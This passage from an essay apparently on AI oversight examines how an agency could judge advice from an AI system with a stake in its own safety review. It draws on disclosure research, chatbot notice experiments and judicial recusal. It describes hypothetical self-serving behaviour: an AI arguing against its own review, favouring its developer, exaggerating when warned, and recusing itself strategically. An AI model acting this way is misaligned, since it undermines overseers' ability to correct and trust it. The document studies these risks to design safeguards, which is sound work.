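Where an expert witness discloses qualifications, the developer would disclose the system's relevant training, including whether it had rewarded the model for persuading people and whether the training material included the company's own arguments about regulation. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), makers of proprietary forensic software are reluctant to reveal their methods even in court, although a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require them to disclose their error rates, training data and validation studies.

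For an AI advisor, the equivalent of an expert's past testimony is a record of its earlier answers to the same question, including those from previous versions and those the developer obtained before approaching the agency. Neal raises the possibility that lawyers hire experts who already favour their side, or put only those with helpful findings on the stand. Neal's survey of 206 forensic psychologists found that some experts also choose sides themselves. Eighteen would take death penalty cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and they tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for either side. A developer could select answers far more easily, by asking its system the question 50 times and submitting the most convincing reply.

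The last item, which has no equivalent in the expert-witness rules, is the system's answer when its stake favors the opposite recommendation. Getting that answer amounts to repeating the Murrie experiment on a single advisor. Staff would remove the names from a set of test records and ask for a recommendation in two separate conversations. They would say the records belonged to the system's own developer in one conversation and to a rival whose delays would benefit that developer in the other. Suppose that, over 100 sets of records, the system advised dropping the review 70 times for its own developer and 40 times for the rival. Because the records were identical, the difference of 30 percentage points would measure its bias. Migliarini and colleagues' test of self-preservation works much the same way.

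The table separates what the agency or another outsider could check from what someone would have to take on trust.

| Disclosure | What an outsider could verify | What rests on the system's or developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, reasons and records | Whether the cited records exist and support the claim | Whether the list is complete, and whether the stated reasons produced the answer |
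| Stake | Release dates, published prices, audited accounts, the legal effect of dropping the review | Internal forecasts and plans |
| Instructions in force | All of them, if the agency runs the system itself | All of them, if the developer runs it |
| Relevant training | Behaviour in independent tests | Training data and what the developer rewarded, unless inspectors get access |
| Earlier answers | Published answers and the agency's own repeated questions | Answers the developer obtained privately |
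| Answers with the stake reversed | All of them, if the agency runs the test | All of them, if the developer reports the results |

The system's own disclosure is the weakest evidence on the list. The system may lack information about how its developer trained it, and the experts Murrie studied show that even a sincere advisor can be wrong about its own bias. The developer knows how the system was trained but has the same stake in the answer. The agency should therefore put the most weight on the reversal test and on records it can inspect, and should make false statements by the developer punishable.

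A system that recognized the reversal test could answer consistently there and still favor its developer elsewhere. The test would also miss a system biased against safety reviews in general, which would advise dropping a rival's review as readily as its developer's. To catch that bias, the agency would need past cases in which it already knows whether a review turned out to be necessary.

### Who would exclude the advice

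Someone other than the final decision makers should do this checking. In a US trial, the judge can rule on an expert's evidence before the jury hears it, so jurors may never hear an opinion the judge excludes. Similarly, the agency could have a technical team check the records and test results and pass on only the advice that meets its standard.

Suppose the technical team screened the claims of the illustrative highly persuasive advisor (*t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.90) and let through 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Suppose also that the advisor remained just as persuasive about the claims that got through, and that the staff kept the review whenever they received no advice. The advisor would then convince the staff of 85.5% of its true claims and 36% of its false ones. Accuracy would rise from 52.5% to about 75%, although the staff were no better at judging arguments.

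All of this improvement comes from the team's ability to tell true claims from false ones. If the team accepted 90% of both, accuracy would stay at about 52%. The team would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on how well the system argues, such as the original logs, and should examine it before reading the system's argument.

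## Whether disclosing a stake protects the listener

Most people who learn of an advisor's stake have no judge to screen the advice and no opposing lawyer to challenge it. A patient whose surgeon mentions a fee has to decide alone how much to trust the recommendation. The agency's staff would be in the same position if the developer's notice of its interests were the only safeguard on the system's advice. Researchers have studied such notices with human advisors for two decades and, more recently, with chatbots. The notices helped listeners in some experiments, made no difference in others, and left them worse off in a few.

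### Advisors who cannot refuse the conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported two ways disclosure can fail. Listeners discounted a biased advisor's recommendations too little, even when they knew about the conflict, and advisors gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. Advisors did this partly out of moral licence, the feeling that biased advice is acceptable once the listener has been warned, and partly out of strategy, exaggerating to make up for the discount they expected.

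Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, reproduced the problem in a simple game. Each of 97 advisors saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled. A partner saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate how many were filled in the whole grid, with the advisor's help. The partner earned $5 for coming within ten of the correct number. The advisor earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high, and could not opt out of these pay terms.

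The advisors' advice was too high by an average of 29 dots when their pay stayed secret and 92 dots when they had to reveal it. Partners who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, yet their estimates were 100 dots too high on average, compared with 14 among partners who didn't know. Disclosure raised the advisors' average earnings from $3.53 to $6.09. The partners' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.65, although that drop was not quite statistically significant.

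Later work supports the effect on advisors more firmly than the effect on listeners. Sah repeated another experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in which advisors recommend house prices to people who know less about the houses. The advisors again exaggerated more when they had to disclose. The listeners did not discount the advice more, and their estimates showed little sign of getting worse. Sah had to pool the results with those of the original experiment to detect that disclosure had cost the listeners money.

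In experiments with working professionals, Sah found that disclosing a stake improved the advice where professional norms put the client first and worsened it where they favoured profit. Sah attributes this to disclosure making advisors think about what their profession expects of them.

### Why people follow advice they trust less

The partners in the dot game might have followed inflated advice because they had little else to go on, but Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran a game in which the listener could see which option was better. Listeners chose between two dice with known prizes. Die A was worth more than twice as much as Die B on average, and over 95% of people in pilot tests preferred it. Advisors earned a reward only if the listener took Die B, and about 85% of them recommended Die B. The share of listeners who followed that advice rose from 52% when advisors did not disclose the reward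 to 81% when they did, even though disclosure made listeners trust the advice less.

Choosers felt uncomfortable about depriving the advisor of the reward. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure starts to sound like a request for a favour. They also describe "insinuation anxiety", a reluctance to imply that the advisor is biased. Both pressures appeared in an experiment on a ferry to Connecticut, where a man offered more than 250 passengers a choice between $5 for answering a survey and a lottery worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, only 8% chose the lottery. That rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he also said he would get a bonus if they chose it.

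Because these pressures are social, the effect of disclosure depends on who makes it and whether the advisor is present. In another die-roll experiment, 84% of choosers followed the advice when the advisor disclosed the conflict, but only 52% did when a third party disclosed it. They trusted the advice about equally little in both cases. Letting choosers revise their decision after the advisor had left cut compliance from 88% to 50%. In the first experiment, however, 52% of choosers who had not been told about the conflict also followed the advice. Third-party disclosure therefore seems to have avoided the harm of personal disclosure without adding any protection, although this comparison is between separate experiments.

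A disclosure can even make an adviser seem more expert. Sah and other researchers studied recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons at US veterans' hospitals told men that they had localised prostate cancer. Some of the surgeons admitted to a bias towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had opted for surgery, compared with 26% of patients whose surgeons had not admitted a bias. The two groups of surgeons may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing the doctor. Adding the admission raised the share who chose surgery from 65% to 74% and increased the men's trust in the surgeon's expertise.

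Disclosure avoided most of these problems in a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital. The hospital itself wrote to patients before their appointments if their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more, and it explained the risks and benefits of these relationships. The trial covered just over 1,900 patients at two clinics, some of whom received only the standard appointment letter. Afterwards, 57% of patients knew about their doctor's conflict. But those who received the disclosure trusted their doctors as much as the others did and missed or cancelled no more appointments. Among those who remembered the letter, 6% said it affected their opinion of the doctor.

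Sah suspects that the patients found reasons to keep trusting a doctor who would be hard to replace. An agency could easily do the same with the developer's system if it had no other source as well informed.

### When advisors can refuse the conflict

In a second version of the dot game, Sah and Loewenstein let the advisors choose between earning $5 if the estimate was accurate to within ten dots and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The share who took the conflicted option was 63% when the choice stayed secret and 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

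The advisors who refused the conflict earned less as a result, and about three-quarters of them gave an ethical reason. Those who accepted it did not exaggerate significantly more when the conflict was disclosed than when it was not. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that advisors who never had a choice more easily feel morally licensed to exaggerate, because they can tell themselves they have been honest about something they could not help.

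A third experiment, with 248 advisors, added voluntary disclosure. Advisors accepted the conflict in 39% of cases when it stayed secret, in 16% when they had to disclose it and in 24% when they could choose whether to disclose it. Under the voluntary rule, all the advisors who refused the conflict announced that they had refused it. The rule may have worked so well because the researchers told the partners whenever an advisor chose to stay silent. Outside the experiment, people can more easily miss that something wasn't disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein cite, for example, research showing that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews.

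Disclosure helped in these two experiments mainly because it changed which conflicts the advisors accepted, so the partners did not have to become better at judging advice. This is the most useful finding in the research on human advisors for an overseer facing a very persuasive advisor, because the benefit arises before the advisor makes any argument.

### Notices about chatbots

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure that people who use a chatbot know they are dealing with an AI system. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this knowledge makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that had been instructed to win support for the policy without admitting that aim. One group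 saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group saw the label and also read what the chatbot was trying to do, including part of its actual instructions and the order to conceal its goal.

Opinions shifted by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the fuller notice. The label gave people little new information, since at least 98% in every group realised they had talked to an AI. Those who read the fuller notice reported mentally arguing against the chatbot more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the notice made the difference. Because the topics were matters of opinion, the experiment also does not show whether people were resisting bad arguments or good ones.

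In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), some warnings about political bias made people resist advice that was probably good. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. A general notice that AI systems can be biased made no difference. A notice that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed made the conversation 23% less effective. Adding facts about the politics of the chief executive of OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, increased the reduction to 28%.

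With this stronger notice, the share of participants who gave up the mistaken belief entirely fell from 34% to 22%. If the economists are right, the notice made people less accurate by lowering *t*, the rate at which true claims convince. The chatbot argued only for the consensus view, so the experiment could not show whether *f*, the rate for false claims, would have fallen more than *t* did.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two index funds. Fees made one fund better whatever the market did, but participants had to do some calculation to see which. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Other participants consulted a chatbot that promoted one of the two funds at random. Some of them learned that their bank had supplied the chatbot and would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Another participant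 played the bank and received real money.

Greubel and colleagues expected this disclosure to weaken the chatbot's influence on investors, but it had no statistically significant effect on their choices. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% of investors chose that fund without the disclosure and 90.0% with it. When it promoted the worse one, 34.4% chose the better fund without the disclosure and 35.2% with it. If good and bad advice were equally common, 62.6% of the investors who knew about the bank's interest would have chosen the better fund, slightly fewer than with no advice. However, the disclosure was vague, so investors did not know which choice earned the bank its bonus or how large the bonus was.

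Warning shoppers that a chatbot would promote certain products did not clearly protect them in an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted them. Among participants who were told in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them, 55.5% still chose one. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the margins of error are also consistent with a drop about twice as large.

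Participants do not seem to have fully absorbed the labels. When the researchers explained the whole set-up at the end and offered a dollar in exchange for the book, the share of people who wanted to keep their choice fell by about five percentage points. The drop was as large among those who had seen the labels as among those who had not.

A notice can also change what people think of an advisor without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner stating that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot a little less and found it less objective than the other participants did. But they were about as sure that they had been in the right,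 and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a slight effect on how right people felt.

Trust is a poor measure of whether disclosure protects the listener. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that exposes manipulative tactics lowered the average rating of trust in a chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5, but an overseer would need to know whether people also made better decisions.

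### Why the results differ

The table compares the notices in these five experiments.

| Notice | Direction of the bias stated? | What people had to decide | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No | Their view of a policy | None |
| Goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Yes | Their view of a policy | Cut by about half |
| AI can be biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | No | Whether an economic claim is true | None |
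| Bias towards the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Yes | Whether an economic claim is true | Cut by 23–28% |
| Bank has an interest (Greubel and colleagues) | No | Which fund to buy | None |
| Sponsored products (Salvi and colleagues) | Yes | Which book to take | Small and not significant |
| Chatbot agrees too readily (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Yes | Whether they had behaved well | No reliable effect |

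The content of the notice explains part of the pattern. None of the three notices that left out the direction of the bias had a detectable effect. Of the four that stated it, only two clearly reduced the chatbot's influence.

The source and timing of the notice explain less, because in every case it came from the researchers' website or instructions rather than the chatbot, and people could read it before they decided anything. Attention may have played a part, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept people on the notice for at least ten seconds before the chat, while Ibrahim and colleagues only placed a banner above the chat.

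The kind of decision probably matters more. Both notices that worked concerned public questions on which people already had opinions, and in both experiments people argued with the chatbot more after reading the notice. Someone comparing fund fees has no such counterarguments ready and may not notice a misleading calculation. Someone choosing a book has little reason to resist an appealing description, especially when the sponsored titles are no worse than the rest. People in a dispute may like hearing that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, and their labels did not change that feeling.

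None of these researchers tested the same notice on several kinds of decision, so this explanation is still a guess. If it is correct, a notice may do little to protect the agency, whose decision looks more like choosing a fund than forming a political opinion. The agency's question has a right answer, but the staff cannot easily work it out, and the advisor knows the material better than they do. Unlike the investors, the staff could spend weeks looking for counterarguments. A notice might prompt them to do so, but the search would then protect them more than the notice itself.

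### What carries over to an AI advisor

The social pressures that made disclosure backfire with human advisors should be weaker with an AI system. Few officials would follow a chatbot's recommendation just to avoid disappointing it, but they might feel awkward about rejecting the advice in front of the developer's employees, whom they may have worked with for years. Greubel and colleagues found no sign that investors followed the chatbot more often once they knew that another person stood to gain. But those investors did not know which choice would benefit that person, so they could not have done them a favour on purpose. The agency can easily avoid this social pressure if it, rather than the developer, gives staff the notice and has them decide without the developer in the room.

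The credential effect could be just as strong with an AI system. In Finke and Casper's study, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes volunteered its maker's interest, and it might come across much as the frank surgeons did. A system that admits to a stake in the review also reminds the staff that it has inside knowledge of the review. None of the chatbot experiments tested this, because the chatbots never disclosed anything themselves.

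Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately kept their chatbot from knowing which notice people had seen, so they did not test whether an AI system exaggerates when it knows that the listener has been warned. Their result covers only how disclosure affects listeners, but in the dot game much of the damage came from the advisors. Whether or not anything like moral licence applies to a language model, the strategic motive might. A model trained to persuade sceptical users could learn to push harder when it detected scepticism.

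The agency can ask the system for its recommendation in two separate conversations, telling it in only one that staff will see a notice about its stake, and compare the answers. This is rarely possible with human advisors. If the system argues harder when told about the notice, the agency can attach the notice without telling it.

The most important distinction is between conflicts an advisor can avoid and those it cannot. An AI system cannot give up its stake in its own oversight, so a duty to disclose cannot lead it to avoid that conflict. In this respect it resembles the advisors in the first dot game. Its developer could avoid some conflicts by ending bonuses for early releases, keeping its own arguments about regulation out of the training data, no longer rewarding the model for changing people's minds, and letting the agency write the system prompt. But it could not give up the money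 it makes when a new version comes out sooner.

A disclosure rule might therefore do more good by changing the developer's behaviour than by informing the staff. Sah and Loewenstein point to a possible precedent. After the District of Columbia made drug companies disclose what they spent on marketing there, that spending, including gifts to doctors, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010, though it is unclear whether the companies or the doctors drove the change. Timing would be important, because the advisors in the dot game knew about the duty to disclose when they chose their pay, whereas a developer that first learned of the rule after training its model could only report what it had already done.

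Embarrassment is less certain to outweigh a large commercial gain. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters more as the temptation grows, since a doctor who admits to taking a free holiday loses more respect than one who admits to taking a free pen. But the advisors they studied gave up a few dollars at most, while a developer might give up millions.

### A discount of unknown size

Even staff who read a notice carefully, believe it and feel no pressure to comply would not know how much to discount the advice. In the first dot game, the advisors who had to disclose overstated the number by 92 dots on average, but about a third did not overstate it by more than ten. A partner who subtracted 92 from every recommendation would have turned the honest ones into serious underestimates.

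The same problem arises with a yes-or-no recommendation. Suppose that half of all reviews are safe to drop, and consider three AI systems whose developers all profit when the agency drops one. The first system recommends dropping 80% of the reviews that are safe to drop and 20% of those that are not. By Bayes' rule, its recommendation to drop a review raises the probability that dropping it is safe from 50% to 80%. The second recommends dropping 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the others, which raises the probability only to 60%. The third always recommends dropping the review, so the probability stays at 50%. All three could truthfully carry the same notice, so staff couldn't use it to tell the systems apart. They might throw away the first system's good advice or be far too confident in the third's.

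A useful notice would therefore include a measurement of the bias, such as the result of the reversal test. To calculate the probabilities above, the staff would also need the system's record on past cases with known answers.

Without such measurements, the staff would have to estimate the bias from the advice itself. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect reasoner can fail at this. The paper simulates a user who is unsure about some fact and talks to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round the chatbot picks a piece of evidence, either at random or because it best supports the opinion the user has just expressed. The user knows the chatbot may be flattering them and uses Bayes' rule to estimate both the truth and how often the chatbot flatters.

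In a simulation, an ideally rational user who knew that a chatbot might be flattering them was less likely to become almost certain of something false, but the risk remained, even when the chatbot misled them only by choosing which true evidence to report. The chatbot reinforced whatever the user happened to think and had no fixed conclusion to promote, so it is only partly comparable to a system arguing against its own review. But if an ideal reasoner can go wrong after a warning, ordinary officials can too.

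Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge fully understands the prosecutor's strategy. The agency could be in the judge's position. Suppose 30 of every 100 reviews are safe to drop, and the agency drops a review only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe to drop. With no further information, the agency keeps all 100 and is right about 70 of them.

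Suppose the developer offers a safety test and discloses exactly how it works. All 30 safe cases pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 cases that pass are safe, which just meets the agency's standard, so the agency drops those 60 reviews and keeps the other 40. It wrongly drops 30 reviews, so it again makes 70 correct decisions out of 100. The agency understands the test perfectly but is no more accurate, and the developer avoids 60 reviews. More disclosure would not help, because the developer has already disclosed everything. The agency would need a test that fewer unsafe cases pass, and the developer has no reason to design one.

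## Recusal on the model of judges

If the agency cannot tell how far to discount the system's advice, it could ask someone else instead. Under recusal, a participant with a conflict of interest withdraws from one matter, and someone without the conflict normally takes over. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company leaves a case against it to a colleague.

If the developer's AI system recused itself from the question of its own safety review, the immediate effect would be the same as under a ban, because the staff would not hear its argument. But a ban covers every question about the system's oversight and provides no substitute advisor. Under recusal, the agency decides for each question whether the system has a conflict and, if so, looks for another advisor.

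### When a US judge must step aside

Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code requires federal judges to recuse themselves from any case in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", so an appearance of bias is enough. It also lists specific conflicts that require recusal, including personal bias, first-hand knowledge of disputed facts, earlier work on the same matter and close relatives who are involved in the case. Judges must withdraw if they know that they, a spouse or a child living at home own any stake in a party to the case, "however small", though shares held through a mutual fund usually don't count.

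The parties may agree to keep a judge whose only problem is appearance, provided the judge first explains the problem fully on the record. They cannot waive a listed conflict. A judge who discovers a financial interest after spending substantial time on a case can sometimes stay on it by selling the interest.

An AI system advising on its own review would have a listed conflict, since its developer is in effect a party. The ban on waivers also makes sense here, because the developer would agree to let its system advise, but the people an unsafe release might harm would not be there to object.

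### Judges who rule on their own conflicts

The statute tells judges to disqualify themselves, so the person with the conflict is usually the first to rule on it. The US Supreme Court considered an extreme state-court example in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had awarded $50 million against Massey, a coal company. Before the company appealed, its chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the court that would hear the case, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside, and twice joined 3–2 majorities that threw out the award.

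Two of Benjamin's colleagues did withdraw before the second vote. Photographs had shown one on holiday with Blankenship. The other had criticised Blankenship in public, and Massey had asked him to withdraw. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, chose both replacements, one of whom voted with him.

The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution required Benjamin to withdraw. It accepted his statement that he had searched his motives and found no bias, but based its decision on whether an average judge in his position would be likely to stay neutral. Justice Kennedy argued for the majority that judges can misread their own motives, and that others cannot easily review a judge's private search of them. Murrie's experiment supports him, because the forensic experts in it favoured the side that hired them without seeming to know it. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent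 that a "probability of bias" was too vague a standard for judges to apply.

The Supreme Court now uses software to check for some of the justices' conflicts of interest. Its *Revisions to Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) require parties to list their stock ticker symbols, along with those of any parent company. The software then compares the parties and their lawyers with lists from each justice's chambers, according to Howe in *Supreme Court updates recusals process*. This might prevent late discoveries like one Howe describes from January 2026, when Justice Alito withdrew from an oil case less than a week before the hearing because he owned stock in a company involved. But the software only flags conflicts, and as FindLaw points out, the justices still decide whether to step aside.

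### When every judge has a stake

Recusal under Section 455 depends on another judge being available. In *United States v. Will* (1980), a group of federal judges sued after Congress blocked or reduced pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges, in four consecutive years. Every federal judge who might have heard the case, including every Supreme Court justice, had an interest in the result, so no disinterested judge was available to replace them.

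The Court applied the rule of necessity, under which a judge with a stake in a case must hear it if nobody else can. It traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford judged a case in which he was a party because the law provided no other judge. The Court reasoned that section 455 is meant to give people a fair hearing, and that disqualifying every judge would leave them with no hearing. The justices then ruled for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two.

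Even where necessity allowed a conflicted judge to hear the case, the lower court looked for the least conflicted one. It gave the first lawsuit to a new appointee who joined the court too late to claim any of the disputed pay, though even that judge had an interest in how well the law protects judicial salaries.

### What changes when the conflicted party only advises

A court has to decide the cases that come before it, which justifies the rule of necessity. The agency has to decide about the review, but it has no duty to hear any particular advisor first. If every AI system had a conflict, the staff could still consult human experts, read the test records themselves, or keep the review in place until they had better evidence. An agency should therefore be more reluctant than a court to rely on necessity. The staff are also unlikely to notice a wrong answer to a question that only the conflicted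 system can answer.

Withdrawal also achieves less when the participant only advises. An advisor has no vote to give up, as a recused judge does, and withdrawing does not undo its influence on what the staff already believe.

Section 455 also disqualifies a judge who has first-hand knowledge of disputed facts, but the agency consults the AI system for that kind of knowledge. The agency could treat the recused system as a witness that points out relevant records, while another advisor makes the recommendation. This would keep some of the information that a ban would lose. The system might still point only to records that favour its developer, so the other advisor should be able to search all the records.

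### How many AI systems would have to step aside

A judge is one person, but a developer can run thousands of copies of one model and offer several models. The agency would have to decide whether recusal applies to one conversation, one model, every model from that developer or all AI systems.

The narrowest option is to close the conversation and start again with the same model. This could remove some bias, because a model's preferences depend partly on how the prompt describes it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked them to write one beside each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o showed no preference when the prompt didn't identify it. More than 90% of its pairings favoured GPT when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and fewer than 1% did when the prompt identified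 it as a rival.

The effect was smaller when models gave advice. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. Across this and two other scenarios, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests, and telling them to be neutral hardly helped. The agency could start a new conversation and leave the system's name out of the prompt, but that would not change the model's training or its developer's interests.

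Newer models favour their own work even when they cannot see who wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked them. The figure ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better answers alone would not raise a model's figure, because the measure compares different judges' rankings of the same answer.

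Showing the names reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so the models may be responding to familiar style or reasoning. Doctors have not finished rating the answers, so nobody yet knows whose rankings were closest to expert opinion. Still, an agency should not ask a model to check a recommendation that the same model wrote.

Another model from the same developer may be only a slightly better replacement. Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.27 places towards answers from a model's own family, meaning the models that one developer builds on similar lines, but this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family bias separately, using 9,312 judgments from four families of older open models in which no model judged its own text. Each judge picked the better of two answers. All four families received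 more support from their own judges than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of the difference was associated with how predictable the judge found the text.

The choice of judges affected the results. Other panels reached a different outcome from a panel balanced across the families in 18.5% of cases. But the order of the answers also mattered, and the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the two answers. Not every judge favours its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

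A better reason to exclude all the developer's models is that they share its commercial stake. Finke and Casper found that some companies' models are biased towards their maker in news about regulation. That bias is also closer to the agency's question than a preference for familiar prose.

The broadest option, excluding all AI systems, would make sense if they shared a bias in favour of AI. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) provides some evidence of one, reporting that models tended to prefer product and paper descriptions written by AI to those written by people. A later reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in those experiments. If models share the preference, switching to another developer's model would not remove it.

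The bias may extend to AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the models' five-item lists and usually came first when it appeared. No one knows how often it should have appeared, so the researchers also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI, and all 11 overestimated AI salaries by more. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real salaries in these pairs differed by less than 3%.

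These results do not show that AI systems favour weaker supervision of AI. None of the experiments tested this, and a model could overrate AI careers while supporting strict safety reviews. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that models' attitudes to algorithms depended on whether researchers asked about trust directly or had the models choose whom to rely on after seeing examples of past performance.

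The table sets out what each option would remove.

| Who steps aside | What this removes | What could remain | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Earlier arguments and any identity given in the prompt | Bias from training and the developer's stake | The same model in a new conversation |
| One model | The model's preference for its own text | The developer's stake and family resemblance | Another model from the developer |
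| Every model from the developer | The developer's direct stake | A rival's own stake and any bias AI systems share | A rival developer's model |
| All AI systems | Any bias AI systems share | Human experts' ties to the industry | Human experts |

The right choice depends on how broad the question is. If the agency is considering dropping the review for one developer, that developer's models have a direct stake and its rivals' models have a different one. If the agency is considering ending reviews for everyone, all the developers would gain, so a rival's model would be a poor replacement.

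Courts similarly distinguish direct interests from remote ones. The *Caperton* opinion describes an Alabama justice who cast the deciding vote in an insurance case while pursuing a nearly identical lawsuit of his own. The Supreme Court held that he should have withdrawn. His colleagues might have gained slightly as members of a large group of policyholders, but the Court considered that interest too remote to disqualify them. By analogy, a general tendency to favor AI might not disqualify a system from advising, but it would be disqualified if its advice directly affected its developer's release dates.

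### Fixing the conflicts in advance

In *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, Yglesias raises three objections to recusal for AI systems. The essay compares AI systems with the outside experts who review grant proposals for the US National Science Foundation. A reviewer who recently wrote a paper with the applicant has to step aside, and this works because the other reviewers did not write that paper. But an AI system's interest in its own continued use may extend to its replacement. If the replacement is another copy of the same model, it has the same conflict.

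Yglesias also objects to relying on self-report. A rule that relies on the system to disclose its own conflict requires the system to be honest about the thing the agency doubts. Some models occasionally disclose a conflict, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it declined to advise on a boycott of Anthropic. But the agency could not treat a system's silence as proof that it had no conflict.

The remaining objection is that a capable system could use recusal strategically. It might withdraw when it expected a more favourable replacement, or stay when it ought to go, and the agency might not notice in either case. Suppose the developer's system advised only when the records supported dropping a review, and otherwise recused itself. Every recommendation it gave could be sound, but it would never tell the staff why a review should be kept. A developer could also demand the removal of human experts who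 had criticised it, as Massey asked a critical judge to withdraw.

Yglesias replies that the institution can define classes of conflict in advance and check for them outside the model. The National Science Foundation does this with human reviewers, using categories such as a shared institution or a recent joint publication. For AI, a register would flag certain kinds of decisions before anyone consulted the system. In the essay's example of an AI that interviews job applicants, the register would cover jobs in the team that owns the system or chooses AI suppliers. The AI would still conduct those interviews and write an assessment, but would not give a score. A second system would assess the transcript independently, and a named manager would make the decision.

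The agency's register could cover any question whose answer would change what a system may do, how often the agency tests it or when its developer can release it. An official would check each question against the register before staff opened a conversation. The agency would also need to know who built and who owns each possible replacement. A small company's product may run on a model from the recused developer, or that developer may own part of the company. Developers could therefore be required to declare their investors and the models they build on, as parties at the Supreme Court declare their parent companies.

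A fixed list will miss some conflicts. For example, the answer to a question about the agency's software budget might determine whether the agency can afford its own tests. The agency could catch these conflicts by adding a general appearance test like the one in section 455, as long as someone other than the system or its developer applied it.

The register is a better remedy for the problems of self-report and strategic withdrawal than for the problem of a shared stake. If every available system has a conflict, officials can record that, but they still have no system without one to consult. Yglesias accepts this limit and considers recusal useful only when some, but not all, possible advisors have the conflict.

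### Recusal when the advisor is far more persuasive

When the persuasion gap is large, recusal helps because the staff only have to establish who has a stake, and they can do much of that from ownership records and the legal effect of the decision. It protects them only if the system has not already shaped their views, does not control when it steps aside, and is replaced by an independent advisor.

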